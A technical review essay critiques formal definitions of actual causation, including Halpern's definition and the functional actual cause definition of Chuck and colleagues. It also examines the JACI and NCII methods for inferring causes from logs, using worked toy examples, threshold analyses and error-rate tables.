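Chuck and colleagues also claim to preserve abnormal inflation, people's tendency to regard an unusual event as more of a cause. Their definition does this for the obstacle, which counts as a cause only when it is in the way, but not for the simplest case in the psychological experiments, where an outcome needs two events and one of them is unusual. They tested the definition on an outcome of this form. When both events occur, there are two equally good ways to draw the regions, one that makes the first event the cause and one that makes the second event the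 cause. So if a robot drops its parcel only when the floor is wet and the load is heavy, the definition doesn't favour the wet floor as the cause, however rare wet floors are.

Real states are not equally likely. A small example shows what could change if we weighted each state by its probability, as Chuck and colleagues suggest for future work. Suppose the obstacle is a shelf that stands at 502 in 95% of runs and is never at 501, and the pusher starts at 500. The block ends at 501 if the shelf is at 502, and at 502 otherwise. For this position of the pusher, the pusher's region can contain only one of the two results. Suppose that states with the other result go to the region for both variables. If we count states equally, the 999 positions away from 502 outnumber the single position at 502, but if we weight them by frequency, the single position wins:

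| Shelf's position | Block ends at | Causes if states count equally | Causes if weighted by frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 502 | 501 | pusher and shelf | pusher |
| Elsewhere | 502 | pusher | pusher and shelf |

In the weighted answers, the shelf has the same role as oxygen in the fire example. It is a background condition while it is in its usual place, but if somebody has removed it, its absence helps explain why the block went further than usual.

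Weighting doesn't always have this effect. Suppose instead that the shelf stands at 501 in 95% of runs and the pusher starts at 499. In one run the shelf is missing and the block moves. Most people would mention the missing shelf, but even with weighting, the pusher remains the only cause. The blocked states can't enter the pusher's region, because moving the pusher would not have changed their outcome. That leaves only clear states to fill the region, however rare they are.

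### Variables, ranges and rules

Chuck and colleagues compare the distant obstacle to the Queen of England, who also could have changed the outcome and didn't. Yet their definition doesn't exclude the Queen as a cause in the usual model, where she and the owner each either water the flowers or don't. This is another of the simple forms they tested. When neither waters the flowers, there are again two equally good ways to draw the regions. One makes the owner's neglect the cause, and the other makes the Queen's neglect the cause.

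We can break the symmetry by describing the Queen in more detail, with 1,001 possible activities, only one of which is watering these flowers. The owner's choice now determines the flowers' fate in 2,001 of the 2,002 states, so it is natural to choose a large region for the owner, even though nothing about the Queen or the flowers has changed. Similarly, the obstacle looked so clearly irrelevant partly because we recorded its exact position and not just whether it was in the way.

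The definition also doesn't account for norms of conduct. In the story about the pens, the receptionist has a problem only if both the professor and the assistant take a pen. This has the same form as the wet floor and the heavy load, so the definition can't rank the professor above the assistant as a cause, although participants clearly did. Changing the department's rules would not alter any state or equation. Chuck and colleagues write that their approach also formalises prescriptive causes, but nothing in the four clauses distinguishes what ought to happen from what does happen.

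Whether this is a fault depends on the question. Someone explaining how a policy chooses its actions has reason to want an answer that doesn't depend on the building's rules. But an investigator studying a brake sensor that fails in two runs out of three has no such reason, because most of the visited states include the failure. The investigator could give less weight to states that violate a norm, but that requires the kind of judgement the regions were supposed to make unnecessary.

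### Drawing the regions to suit an answer

We have drawn the regions sensibly so far, but the equation for an invariant preimage does not require this. A region with a single state satisfies it trivially, for any variable. We could therefore move the state with the pusher at 499 and the obstacle at 200 into the obstacle's region, as long as no other state there has the obstacle at 200 and a different outcome. The distant obstacle would then pass AC1, AC2(a) and AC2(b).

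AC3 is meant to prevent arbitrary regions, and it discourages naming two variables where one is enough. But the pusher and the obstacle are one variable each, so naming either adds the same amount to the total, and AC3 as written allows both. The engineer and the user tie for the same reason.

The rocket is a harder case. When both thrusters fire, neither is necessary by itself, so a region defined by the thrusters needs two variables, while one defined by the bird needs only one. The bird therefore takes precedence under AC3 as the cause of the launch in all 1,000 states where both thrusters fire and the bird is out of the way. Chuck and colleagues state that their definition identifies the thrusters as the cause, but this doesn't follow from the four clauses.

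What makes the intended regions seem natural is how far we can extend them around the actual state. We can measure this by holding the candidate at its actual value and counting how many combinations of the other variables preserve the outcome:

| Candidate | Combinations that preserve the outcome |
|---|---|
| Pusher at 499 | 1,000 of 1,001 |
| Obstacle at 200 | 1 of 1,001 |
| Both thrusters on | 1,000 of 1,001 |
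| Bird at 200 | 3 of 4 |
| User enters 500 | 999 of 1,000 |
| Engineer takes action 200 | 1 of 1,000 |

The regions for the obstacle and the engineer would be contrived, since each needs a special exception for the actual state. The bird's region would not be contrived, because the rocket launches in most cases anyway with the bird at 200. Adding more thrusters makes the bird's region seem even less contrived. With ten thrusters, any one of which is enough, the rocket still launches in 1,023 of the 1,024 combinations.

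With a threshold of 5%, Chuck and colleagues' optional α₁-necessity would exclude all three unwanted causes, because only about one in a thousand of the alternatives to each would have changed the outcome. It would keep the pusher, the user and the pair of thrusters. The regions would still be needed to bring the obstacle back in when it blocks the path, but the threshold, rather than the regions, would exclude it when it is far away. The threshold would also remove the explanation for why the block stays put when the pusher is at 10.

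## How small the set of causes should be

A shorter list of causes is easier to read but can leave out something that mattered. In most definitions, the minimality clause only removes unnecessary parts from causes that the other clauses have found. In the functional actual cause (FAC) definition of Chuck and colleagues, the clause also sets the boundaries between regions of states, so it helps determine which variables are causes.

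### Local and global minimality

Halpern's AC3 applies to one candidate cause in one situation, and excludes it if part of it would satisfy the other clauses alone. How much AC3 excludes depends on those clauses. Under the original 2001 definition, every cause consists of a single variable, a result by Eiter and Lukasiewicz that Chockler and Halpern rely on in *Responsibility and Blame*. Under the 2015 version, a pair such as the lightning and the match can be a cause, because neither satisfies the other clauses alone.

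FAC's condition is global. Suppose we give every state a label, which is the set of variables we name as causes there. The states that share a label form one region. The cost of the whole labelling is

L = Σ |Iₖ| × |bₖ|

where |Iₖ| is the number of states in region k and |bₖ| is the number of variables in its label. AC3 requires the labelling with the lowest cost. We therefore can't settle what caused one event without labelling every other state as well.

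Chuck and colleagues prove that the global condition implies a local one. The argument is roughly this:

1. Suppose a state has the label X, and a smaller set Z, part of X, also qualifies as a cause there.
2. Change that state's label to Z. The cost falls by the number of variables dropped, and every other label stays the same.
3. The first labelling was therefore not the cheapest, which contradicts the assumption.

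Step 2 works only if the new label is valid. Z's region must still satisfy invariance after the state joins it, and some change to Z must change the outcome. If either condition fails, Z doesn't qualify as a cause under FAC. This makes the local condition weaker than Halpern's, because Z may fail solely because of the labels we gave to other states.

Suppose a display has two digits, each set by a dial that runs from 0 to 2, so that all nine settings show different numbers. Under Halpern's definition, each dial is a cause of the reading by itself, whatever the setting. FAC can't give that answer, because two settings with the same left digit show different numbers, so the left dial's region can contain only one setting per position, or three in all. The same is true of the right dial. The labelling that names the fewest dials in total therefore names the left dial in three settings, the right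 dial in three and both dials in three, although the display works the same way in all nine.

### The twelve-state mover

Chuck and colleagues test their definition on a small version of the pushing example. A mover stands at 0, 1, 2 or 3 and an obstacle at 0, 1 or 2, which gives twelve states. The mover advances one step unless the obstacle is directly in front of it. The outcome is the mover's next position.

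Naming both variables in every state costs 24. The intended answer names the mover whenever it advances and both variables in the two states where the obstacle blocks it, which costs 10 × 1 + 2 × 2 = 14. But Chuck and colleagues also print a labelling that costs only 12:

| Mover | Obstacle | Mover's next position | Intended causes (cost 14) | Cheaper causes (cost 12) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | mover | obstacle |
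| 0 | 1 | 0 | both | mover |
| 0 | 2 | 1 | mover | obstacle |
| 1 | 0 | 2 | mover | mover |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | mover | obstacle |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | both | obstacle |
| 2 | 0, 1 or 2 | 3 | mover | mover |
| 3 | 0, 1 or 2 | 4 | mover | mover |

We can check by hand that invariance holds for the smaller labelling. Of the four states labelled with the obstacle, only two have it in the same place, at 2, and in both the mover ends at 1. Among the states labelled with the mover, those with the mover at 2 all end with it at 3, and those with it at 3 all end with it at 4. The other two each have the mover in a position that no other state in this group shares.

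Necessity also holds. With the mover at 0 and the obstacle at 0 or 2, moving the obstacle to 1 stops the advance. With the mover at 1, moving the obstacle from 1 to 2 stops the advance, and moving it from 2 to 0 allows an advance. In the states labelled with the mover, starting the mover at 3 would have changed the result, as would starting it at 2 if it was already at 3. No labelling can name fewer than 12 causes in total, because an empty label never passes necessity.

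A smaller set of causes isn't always more accurate. The smallest set here satisfies every clause of the definition and has fewer causes than the intended answer, but it gets the causes wrong. It includes the obstacle as a cause of three advances that happened while the obstacle was out of the way. When the mover is at 0 and the obstacle at 1 does stop it, the set includes only the mover.

The cost function gives other labellings the same value. The six states with the mover at 2 or 3 must be labelled with the mover, because the obstacle can't affect them. The other six can each be labelled with either variable, which gives 64 combinations, and eight of these satisfy invariance. One of the eight labels all ten advances with the mover and both blocks with the obstacle alone. Many people would accept that explanation, but the cost function scores it the same as the bad one.

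### What the threshold adds

To exclude the cheap labelling, Chuck and colleagues add α₀-sufficiency, which limits how often the outcome may change when we hold the named variables fixed and vary the rest. For the mover, the shares are as follows, provided that the witness set is empty:

- If we hold the obstacle fixed and vary the mover, at least half of the mover's four positions change the outcome in every state.
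- If we hold the mover fixed and vary the obstacle, two thirds of the obstacle's positions change the outcome in the two blocked states, and at most one third do in the others.

With a threshold of 40%, the obstacle alone fails in every state, and the mover alone fails only in the two states where the obstacle blocks it. In those two states, both must be named, so only the intended answer, with a cost of 14, remains.

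The threshold has to lie between one third and one half. If it is lower, all six states with the mover at 0 or 1 need both names, and the cost rises to 18. If it is exactly one half, the cost is 13, and the obstacle alone explains the block at 2, but the block at 1 still needs both names. The threshold also rules out the sensible labelling that named only the obstacle for each block.

Chuck and colleagues also kept invariance because, without it, the search selected only the mover when the obstacle at 1 blocked it from leaving 0. But by their formal definition, this can happen only with a threshold of at least two thirds. Invariance adds nothing when the threshold is below one half. If two states agreed on the selected variables but had different outcomes, each outcome would have to occur for more than half of the remaining combinations to pass such a threshold, which is impossible. So a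 threshold strict enough to produce the intended answer for the mover already guarantees the invariance that was supposed to be FAC's distinctive contribution.

### Eight textbook cases

Chuck and colleagues ran an exhaustive search on eight examples from the literature and report that FAC agrees with most of the established verdicts:

| Example | What happened | Cause according to FAC |
|---|---|---|
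| Forest fire | Rain in April, storms in May and June, fire in June | The rain and the June storm together |
| Gang execution | The leader and a gang member both shoot, and the victim dies | The leader |
| Halt and charge | The major and the sergeant both give orders | The major |
| Railroad switch | A train arrives by one of two tracks | The track, or the lack of a breakdown, but never the switch |
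| AND | Both inputs are 1, so the output is 1 | Either input, but not both |
| OR | Both inputs are 1, so the output is 1 | Both inputs together |
| XOR | Exactly one input is 1, so the output is 1 | Either input, but not both |
| Rock throwing | Suzy and Billy both throw, and Suzy's rock hits first | Suzy's throw, or Suzy's hit |

Chuck and colleagues had to add the breakdown to the railroad example because the train could not fail in the original model. If the major in the third example says nothing, FAC gives the major and the sergeant together as the cause. In six of the eight examples, several labelling schemes tie for the lowest cost.

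In the AND case, when both inputs are 0, changing only one doesn't change the output, so the label has to name both. When exactly one input is 0, that input is the cause. When both are 1, changing either one is enough, and naming one input is preferred to naming two, so the two single-input labels tie, as they did for the wet floor and the heavy load.

Chuck and colleagues say that earlier definitions would also count either input as a cause. In *Causes and Explanations*, however, Halpern and Pearl describe a forest that burns only if two matches are both lit. Each match passes the "but for" test, so each is a cause, and both belong in the same answer. FAC instead gives two competing answers, each omitting a match that was necessary for the fire.

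**Forest fire.** A May storm starts a fire unless it rained in April, and a June storm starts one unless the forest has already burned. (The story of the lightning and the match is a different example, with the form of OR.) In the actual case, it rained in April, there were storms in both months, and the forest burned in June. FAC returns four labellings that differ in other states, but in this one they all identify the April rain and the June storm together as the cause of the fire.

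Each of these labellings lists two variables in each of the eight states, for a total of 16. Without the threshold, a labelling with half that total is possible. It lists the May storm in the two states where the fire comes in May and the June weather in the other six. Invariance holds because in those six states the forest burns if and only if there is a June storm. The June storm is then the only cause on the actual occasion. This reasonably explains why there was a fire at all, but not why it came in June, since without the rain the forest would have burned in May.

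In the rock-throwing example, the equations allow only four states, one for each combination of throws. When both children throw, every minimal labelling names Suzy's throw or Suzy's hit, and none names Billy's. This correct result comes from the witness set, which FAC shares with Halpern's definition, because Billy's throw fails the necessity clause before the regions are considered.

When neither child throws, any of the four variables can be labelled the cause of the bottle staying intact. When only Billy throws, either his throw or his hit will do, and when Suzy throws, with or without Billy, either her throw or her hit will do. That gives 4 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 32 tied labellings. Chuck and colleagues regard this ambiguity as inherent in actual causation, since an event can also have several minimal causes under earlier definitions. But under Halpern's definition, Suzy's throw and her hit are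 both causes, one leading to the other, whereas FAC allows only one of them.

The agreement with the literature is also less solid than the list suggests, because different examples need different thresholds. If we apply the formal definition of α₀-sufficiency with an empty witness set, as for the mover, the published answers require these values:

| Example | Threshold that gives the published answer |
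|---|---|
| Forest fire | Below 1/4 |
| Halt and charge | Below 1/3 |
| Mover | At least 1/3 but below 1/2 |
| AND, OR and XOR | At least 1/2 |

No single threshold produces all of these answers. With a threshold of 40%, FAC would name both inputs of AND, which is arguably better than the published answer, but it would also reduce the causes of the forest fire to the June storm. The informal version of the threshold, which counts values of the named variables instead, doesn't help, because XOR would then need a threshold of 100%, which would bring back the mover's bad labelling. Anyone who applies FAC to a new environment therefore has to choose a threshold without a textbook answer to check it against.

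### Trying every labelling

The exhaustive search first lists the labels that satisfy necessity in each state. It then tries every division of the states into regions, discards those that break invariance, and keeps all the remaining divisions that minimise the objective. Two variables give four possible labels, including the empty one, so twelve states allow 4¹² = 16,777,216 labellings. The forest fire example has eight labels and eight states, which gives the same number (8⁸).

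The number of possible labellings grows with the number of states, which multiplies with every added variable. The pushing example has 1,002,001 states, so the number of possible labellings has more than 600,000 digits.

A program can avoid much of this work if it is given the equations. In the mover's case, six of the twelve states had only one possible single-variable label, so 64 combinations were enough to find every labelling at the minimum cost. Such shortcuts rely on analysing the dynamics by hand, so they aren't available to someone who has only a log of a robot's movements. If positions are continuous, there is also no finite list of labellings to search.

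### What a reader loses

In the version of the delivery robot example where the drop required both a wet floor and a heavy load, FAC returns only one of these causes. A reader who sees "the floor was wet" will probably conclude that the load didn't matter, although a lighter load would have saved the parcel. If lightening the load is easier than drying the floor, the explanation omits the better repair. The choice between the two causes is also arbitrary, so a second run of the search on the same accident could return the load instead.

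If either condition alone would have been enough, FAC names both, and the reader may wrongly think that removing one would have changed the outcome. FAC gives a shorter list when each condition was critical than when neither was, but the reader can't tell from the list's length which case applies.

Reporting every tied answer would fix the first kind of explanation, because the reader would see both the floor and the load. But the threshold would have to be applied first, because pooling the mover's eight best-scoring labellings without it would name the obstacle as a cause of advances it had no part in.

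The degree of responsibility that Chockler and Halpern propose, 1/(k + 1) when k other variables have to change first, keeps the two cases apart:

| The outcome requires | What happened | Causes according to FAC | Degree of responsibility of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both events | Both occur | One of the two | 1 |
| Both events | Neither occurs | Both | 1/2 |
| Either event | Both occur | Both | 1/2 |
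| Either event | Neither occurs | One of the two | 1 |

A degree of 1 means that changing this variable alone would have been enough, and a degree of 1/2 means that at least one other variable would have had to change first. Chockler and Halpern suggest using the measure to assess how well a system tolerates faults. A component with a degree of 1 is a single point of failure. If three states of a program each satisfy a requirement that something eventually happen, each state has a degree of 1/3, and the system can lose any two of them and still meet the requirement.

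The degree of responsibility depends on the model, as a yes-or-no verdict does. If the model of the rock-throwing story leaves out whose rock hit the bottle, Suzy's throw has a degree of 1/2, because we first have to suppose that Billy didn't throw. If the model includes whose rock hit, her degree is 1, because we can hold "Billy's rock did not hit" at its actual value. Chockler and Halpern are uneasy about this counterfactual, in which Billy throws and Suzy doesn't, yet Billy's rock still doesn't hit. They mention that a modeller can declare such settings not allowable. This restriction is a simple normality condition, and it brings the degree back to 1/2.

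The degree of responsibility also assumes that we know what happened and how everything works. For uncertain cases, Chockler and Halpern define a *degree of blame*, which is the average degree of responsibility over the situations the agent considered possible before acting, weighted by how likely the agent thought each one was. In their example, ten marksmen fire at a prisoner. Only one has live bullets, and nobody knows which one. That marksman has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the other nine have 0, but every marksman has a degree of blame of 1/10 if each considers all ten equally likely to have the live bullets. Similarly, which part of a robot caused an accident is a different question from whether its operator should have expected one.

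Neither measure shortens the list of causes, and the distant obstacle in the pushing example still has a degree of responsibility of 1. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern, 2014) treats normality and degree of responsibility as separate refinements of the same definition, and an explanation can use both. A normality condition would first remove the obstacles that were out of the way. The degrees would then show whether changing each remaining cause alone would have changed the outcome, and joint causes could all stay in the explanation.

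## Inferring causes from recorded data, and how accurate the results are

Chuck and colleagues developed a method, Joint Optimization for Actual Cause Inference (JACI), for learning causes when only a log of an agent's behaviour is available. In their tests it was usually much more accurate than three simpler methods, but when causes are rare in a log, most of the causes it reports could still be false.

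### Two networks

JACI starts from a log of states, s, and their outcomes, y, and trains two neural networks together. The *selector*, h, takes the whole state as input and outputs a 1 or a 0 for each variable, meaning "keep" or "hide". The *predictor*, f, receives only the variables that the selector keeps, and predicts the outcome from them. The aim of training is to minimise

Σ ( |h(s)| + β × ‖f(s, h(s)) − y‖ )

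The sum runs over the log, |h(s)| is the number of variables kept in state s, the second term contains the size of the prediction error, and β sets how much errors matter. Each round of training has three steps:

1. Run the selector on the recorded states.
2. Keep its choices fixed and adjust the predictor to reduce the prediction error.
3. Keep the predictor fixed and adjust the selector to reduce the whole sum.

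The rounds continue until the networks settle. JACI then reports the variables that the selector keeps in a given state as the causes of the outcome in that state.

Suppose the pusher is at 499 and the obstacle at 200. Keeping the pusher adds a penalty of 1 and is enough to predict that the block ends at 501. Keeping the obstacle too would raise the penalty to 2 without improving the prediction. In general, keeping another variable is worthwhile only if it reduces the prediction error by more than 1/β, so β determines how large an effect a variable must have to be kept.

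Neural networks learn by small adjustments, which isn't possible with a choice that is strictly 0 or 1, so during training the selector outputs a number between 0 and 1 for each variable. JACI treats this number as the probability of keeping the variable and also multiplies the variable by it.

The objective covers only part of the definition of functional actual cause (FAC). It uses the number of variables as a proxy for FAC's global cost and enforces invariance through the prediction error, but it has no term for necessity. Chuck and colleagues instead encourage necessity through the design of the selector, which applies the same small network to each variable's value along with a summary of the whole state. They decided against testing counterfactuals during training because an imperfect model would have made training unstable.

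The sum runs over recorded states, so common states count for more than rare ones. JACI therefore adds the frequency weighting that the definition left out, and it should identify the shelf as a cause only when the shelf is not at 502, its usual location.

### Nothing or everything

The main limitation Chuck and colleagues report is that training can collapse. Without careful tuning, the selector may keep no variables in any state, or all of them in every state.

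Once the selector collapses to passing no variables, it can stay that way. If it hides the obstacle before the predictor has learned to use it, the predictor isn't trained on it. Including the obstacle later then doesn't improve the predictions at first, so the selector continues to hide it. Rare interactions make this worse. In the one-dimensional example, the block moves in only 2,000 of the 1,002,001 states, so a predictor that receives no variables and always outputs 500 is right 99.8% of the time. Chuck and colleagues reduce the risk by updating the two networks in turn and starting the selector's learning rate at a tenth of the predictor's.

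They also replace the fixed β with one that adapts to the size of the error:

β = β̂ × e^(−error)

Here β̂ is a constant between 1 and 10, depending on the environment. They reason that a large error probably means the predictor lacks information, so the selector should not be pushed to hide more.

As printed, the formula does the opposite, because β multiplies the prediction error in the objective. Lowering β when the error is large gives the error less weight and so favours hiding variables. If β̂ is 1, the weighted error is error × e^(−error), which never exceeds 0.37. Keeping one variable adds 1 to the objective, so the objective would be lowest in every state when no variables are kept.

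The formula makes sense if the weight multiplies the number of variables instead. Chuck and colleagues call the parameter the "adaptive lasso rate" in their list of settings, and a lasso is a penalty that limits how many variables a model uses. The mistake is therefore probably in the printed objective rather than in the experiments, but anyone rebuilding JACI from the equations would have to correct it.

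### Three simpler methods

Chuck and colleagues compared JACI with three methods that each train one network to predict the outcome from all the variables and then examine that network.

The first uses gradients, which measure how much the predicted outcome changes when an input changes slightly. *ELDEN* (2023), a method for helping agents explore, treats this as a "but for" test restricted to values near the actual one, and counts a variable as a cause if its gradient exceeds a threshold. The restriction is a normality condition. It excludes the distant obstacle, because moving it slightly from 200 changes nothing, but it also excludes causes whose effects change in steps. For the agent that moves right whenever the target is to the right of the block, shifting a distant target slightly doesn't change the action, so the target's gradient is zero even though its position caused the action.

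The second method uses the attention weights that some networks assign to their inputs. *Counterfactual Data Augmentation using Locally Factored Dynamics* (2020) multiplies the attention weights of successive layers to work out which objects affect which. Chuck and colleagues average the weights that a variable receives and apply a threshold. An input with zero weight can't affect the prediction, but one with a positive weight doesn't necessarily affect it.

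The third method samples counterfactuals by replacing one variable's value with random ones and running the trained network on each. It reports the variable as a cause if the outcome changes enough on average. This is close to α₁-necessity, which sets a threshold on the share of alternatives that change the outcome, but it uses a learned model instead of the equations.

### Questions the log can't answer

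A learned model is reliable only for states like those in its training data, because training corrects its predictions only where there are recorded outcomes to compare them with.

Chuck and colleagues' pushing environment is a 5-by-5-unit area in which solid 1-by-1-unit objects never overlap. If we move an obstacle to a random position inside the walls while the block is near the middle, the obstacle will partly cover the block about a quarter of the time. The log contains no overlapping states, so the network's prediction for one could be almost anything. If that prediction differs from what actually happened, the sampling method counts the difference as evidence that the obstacle was a cause.

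Patterns in the log can create the same problem. Two objects are never in the same place, so an obstacle's position is a weak clue to where the block is. If the network relies on this clue, its predictions for recorded states remain accurate, but they change when we move only the obstacle, even though the environment has no such dependence.

JACI avoids these questions because it hides variables rather than changing their values, and its predictor was trained with hidden variables. The selector can still make mistakes in unfamiliar states. *Causal Dynamics Learning for Task-Independent State Abstraction* (2022) warns that methods whose dependences vary with the state may choose the wrong ones for values outside the training data. Its own method uses one fixed set of dependences for all states. This is safer for prediction, but a fixed set can't distinguish a push that the obstacle blocked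 from one that it didn't.

### The tests

Chuck and colleagues tested the four methods in three kinds of environment where they knew the right answers.

*Random Vectors* is an artificial environment without physical objects. Each variable is a vector, usually of four numbers, with values between −1 and 1. In most versions, the outcome always depends on one "passive" vector, but it depends on the "active" vectors only when a linear function of the current values exceeds a threshold. The active vectors count as causes in those states. For each version, the researchers generated 100,000 states and set aside 10,000 for testing.

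*2D Pushing* has a pusher, a block and three obstacles. In *Mini-Breakout*, a ball bounces between a paddle and three bricks, and the outcome is the ball's next position. The researchers used the simulator's records of which objects interact as the correct answers. The logs contained 500,000 time steps.

These were the average error rates, in per cent:

| Test | JACI | Gradients | Attention | Sampling |
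|---|---|---|---|---|
| One active vector | 3.6 | 8.8 | 48 | 42 |
| Two, with separate effects | 2.6 | 27 | 50 | 42 |
| Three, with separate effects | 4.5 | 41 | 47 | 44 |
| Three, with a joint effect | 2.0 | 17 | 50 | 44 |
| Two in a chain leading to the outcome | 9.3 | 46 | 46 | 47 |
| One, with 20 numbers per vector | 7.7 | 8.0 | 43 | 45 |
| One, rarely a cause | 0.2 | 2.1 | 9.9 | 7.7 |
| 2D Pushing | 13 | 22 | 39 | 41 |
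| Mini-Breakout | 3.6 | 10 | 16 | 35 |

JACI had the lowest average in every test, though it and the gradient method were practically tied with 20 numbers per vector. The researchers chose the other methods' thresholds using the true causes, which gave those methods an advantage. The gradient threshold, for example, was the midpoint between the average for true causes and the average for non-causes. Even so, a single threshold worked badly when several causes had effects of different sizes. JACI used the same threshold throughout, but its results were sensitive to other settings, and someone with an ordinary log has no list of true causes for tuning them.

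Attention and sampling did little better than guessing on most of the vector tests. In one test, the active vector was a cause in fewer than 10% of states, so a program that always answered "no cause" would also have had an error rate below 10%.

Chuck and colleagues attribute the sampling method's failure mainly to networks that handle counterfactual values badly, but there is another explanation in Random Vectors. Suppose the active vector has no effect in the actual state because the linear function is below its threshold. Many other values of the vector would push the function above the threshold and change the outcome, so the sampling method could label the vector a cause even with perfect equations. The test would count this as an error because its right answers are based on the assumption that normality means independence in the given context. The test therefore can't show that independence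 is a better normality condition than probability.

The 13% error rate in 2D Pushing may also have a cause that better training wouldn't remove. Chuck and colleagues note that the block stays where it is both when nothing touches it and when an obstacle completely stops a push. In both cases, the block's current position is enough to predict its next one, so keeping the pusher and the obstacle would add to the penalty in JACI's objective without reducing the error. JACI's objective therefore favours leaving out the obstacle even when it stopped the block, as do the clauses of FAC. This problem didn't arise in the one-dimensional example because the block always started at 500, so its position couldn't serve as the explanation.

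### Rare causes and false reports

Chuck and colleagues resampled the test states so that interactions made up about half of them, but interactions are much rarer in ordinary logs. The pusher affects the block in fewer than 10% of time steps, and interactions occur in fewer than 1% in Mini-Breakout. Resampling is a reasonable way to compare methods, because without it a program that never reported an interaction would score above 99% in Mini-Breakout. But the resulting error rates don't show how many of JACI's reports would be correct in an ordinary log.

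Here is an illustration with assumed numbers. Suppose JACI's error rate of 3.6% applies equally to steps with and without an interaction, and that interactions occur in 1% of 100,000 steps:

| Steps | JACI reports an interaction | JACI reports none |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 with an interaction | 964 | 36 |
| 99,000 without one | 3,564 | 95,436 |

JACI finds nearly all the interactions, but only 964 of its 4,528 reports (about 21%) are correct. By the same calculation, about 43% of reports are correct in 2D Pushing, where the error rate is 13% and interactions occur in 10% of steps.

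The true figures could be better or worse, because an average error rate doesn't separate missed interactions from false alarms. In Mini-Breakout, all of JACI's reports would be correct if its errors were all missed interactions, but only about 12% would be if they were all false alarms. Chuck and colleagues plot the two kinds of error separately only for the test with one active vector.

The calculation applies to a program that scans a whole log for causes. Someone who asks why the ball changed direction at a particular step already knows that something probably happened, and mainly needs to find out which object was responsible. False alarms still matter if there are many candidates. With 100 distant obstacles and a false-alarm rate of 3.6% for each, an explanation of one push would include three to four spurious causes on average, far fewer than the 100 from Halpern's definition but still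 more than the number of true causes.

JACI's training data also needed reweighting, since a network can achieve a low error by ignoring rare events. The researchers couldn't use the true causes to choose the weights, so they trained a *passive model*, which predicts an object's next state from its current state alone. They gave more weight to steps where this model predicts badly, because something else probably affected the object. But an obstacle that completely stops a push leaves the block where the passive model expects it, so these steps don't get the extra weight.

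### What if the object were not there?

Chuck, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Null Counterfactual Factor Interactions for Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, use a much simpler normality condition. They consider FAC's global search intractable and allow only one alternative for each object, which is that it is absent. Object i interacts with object j if removing i changes the probability of what j actually did:

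p(next state of j | s) ≠ p(next state of j | s without i)

They call the absence of an object its *null state* and assume that every object has one. Their method, Null Counterfactual Interaction Inference (NCII), estimates the two probabilities with a learned model.

We can apply the condition by hand to some of the earlier examples:

| What happened | Remove | Result | A cause? |
|---|---|---|---|
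| Pusher at 499, obstacle at 200, block moves | Obstacle | Block still moves | No |
| Pusher at 499, obstacle at 200, block moves | Pusher | Block stays | Yes |
| Pusher at 499, obstacle at 501, block stays | Obstacle | Block moves | Yes |
| Pusher at 10, obstacle at 200, block stays | Pusher | Block still stays | No |
| Both thrusters fire, bird at 200, rocket launches | Bird | Rocket still launches | No |
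| Nobody waters the flowers, and they die | Owner | Flowers still die | No |

The distant obstacle and the bird are no longer causes, and we didn't have to draw regions or choose what share of alternatives must change the outcome. One disadvantage, shown in the last row, is that the condition excludes the owner as well as the Queen, because the flowers go unwatered whether the owner is negligent or absent. Similarly, it can't identify the pusher being too far away as the reason the block didn't move.

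The condition also suits objects better than other variables, because an obstacle can clearly be absent, while it is unclear what the absence of a temperature or a battery level would mean. The answer concerns the whole object, so it can show that the pusher mattered but not whether its position mattered rather than its speed.

### How NCII learns

NCII also uses two networks. The first predicts what each object will do next and can treat any of the others as absent. The second, called the interaction model, predicts directly from a state which objects are interacting. Training alternates between them:

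1. Train the first network on the log, with some objects marked as absent.
2. For each pair of objects, use it to compare how likely the actual result was with and without the possible cause. If the logarithm of the likelihood falls by more than a threshold, count this as an interaction.
3. Train the interaction model to reproduce these results.
4. Use its output to decide which objects to mark as absent in the next round.

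Chuck, Feng and colleagues usually set the threshold at 1, so they count an interaction only if the likelihood falls by a factor of about 2.7 or more. This figure follows their text, which compares log-likelihoods, although their printed equation takes the logarithm of a difference. The interaction model needs one calculation per state instead of one for every pair of objects, and they expect it to generalise better than the direct test.

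The repeated rounds are meant to deal with unfamiliar questions, which are also a problem for NCII. If the first network was never trained on a scene without a certain obstacle, it may give the actual result a low probability only because the scene is unfamiliar. The test would then detect an interaction where there is none.

Ideally, the log would include runs in which different objects were really absent. The vector tests included such runs, because each run of 50 steps left out a random subset of variables. The physical environments did not, so Chuck, Feng and colleagues simulated absences with a passive model, which predicts what an object will do from its own state. If the object does what the model predicts, probably nothing else is affecting it, so they can mark other objects as absent without changing the recorded result.

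This trick has the same weakness as the passive model in JACI. A block completely stopped by an obstacle seems unaffected, so the procedure may mark the obstacle as absent and record that the block stayed still. The network would then falsely learn that the block stays still without the obstacle. More generally, simulated absences come only from steps where the removed object seemed to make no difference, so the network has to generalise to other cases from the rest of its training data.

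### NCII's accuracy

Chuck, Feng and colleagues compared NCII with JACI, gradients, attention and Neural Contextual Decomposition (NCD), an earlier method that also hides some of a predictor's inputs but doesn't penalise the number it keeps. They used logs of one million states for the vector tests and two million for the physical environments. Interactions again made up half of the test data. The table gives the average error rates in per cent, using the more accurate of NCII's two main network designs:

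| Test | NCII | JACI | Gradients | Attention | NCD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vectors, 1 factor | 0.8 | 1.6 | 4.5 | 4.8 | 30.3 |
| Vectors, 2 factors | 1.4 | 2.0 | 33.9 | 27.3 | 22.1 |
| Vectors, 6 factors | 25.1 | 27.3 | 40.2 | 35.4 | 31.1 |
| 2 colliding shapes | 4.5 | 15.3 | 13.7 | 28.6 | 25.3 |
| 6 colliding shapes | 7.4 | 30.6 | 24.0 | 18.4 | 16.0 |
| Air hockey | 11.3 | 16.9 | 47.5 | 39.8 | 14.3 |
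| Robot arm pushing a block | 5.1 | 6.2 | 40.9 | 43.7 | 49.5 |
| Robot arm in a kitchen | 7.2 | 19.7 | 34.6 | 21.8 | 39.2 |

NCII did clearly better than JACI with colliding shapes and in the kitchen. In the block-pushing and six-factor tests, the difference was within the margin of error. Chuck, Feng and colleagues also tried the methods on images of colliding shapes, after the simulator had separated the objects, and found an error rate of 13.9% for NCII and 18.1% for JACI.

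The results also raise doubts about the earlier comparison. Attention had an error rate of 48% in the 2024 test with one active vector, but only 4.8% in the similar test here. The tests differ in their data and other details, so the cause of the improvement is unclear, but the 2024 result can't show that attention is generally useless for finding causes. JACI's ranking is also less secure than it seemed, because JACI did worse than all three older methods with six colliding shapes.

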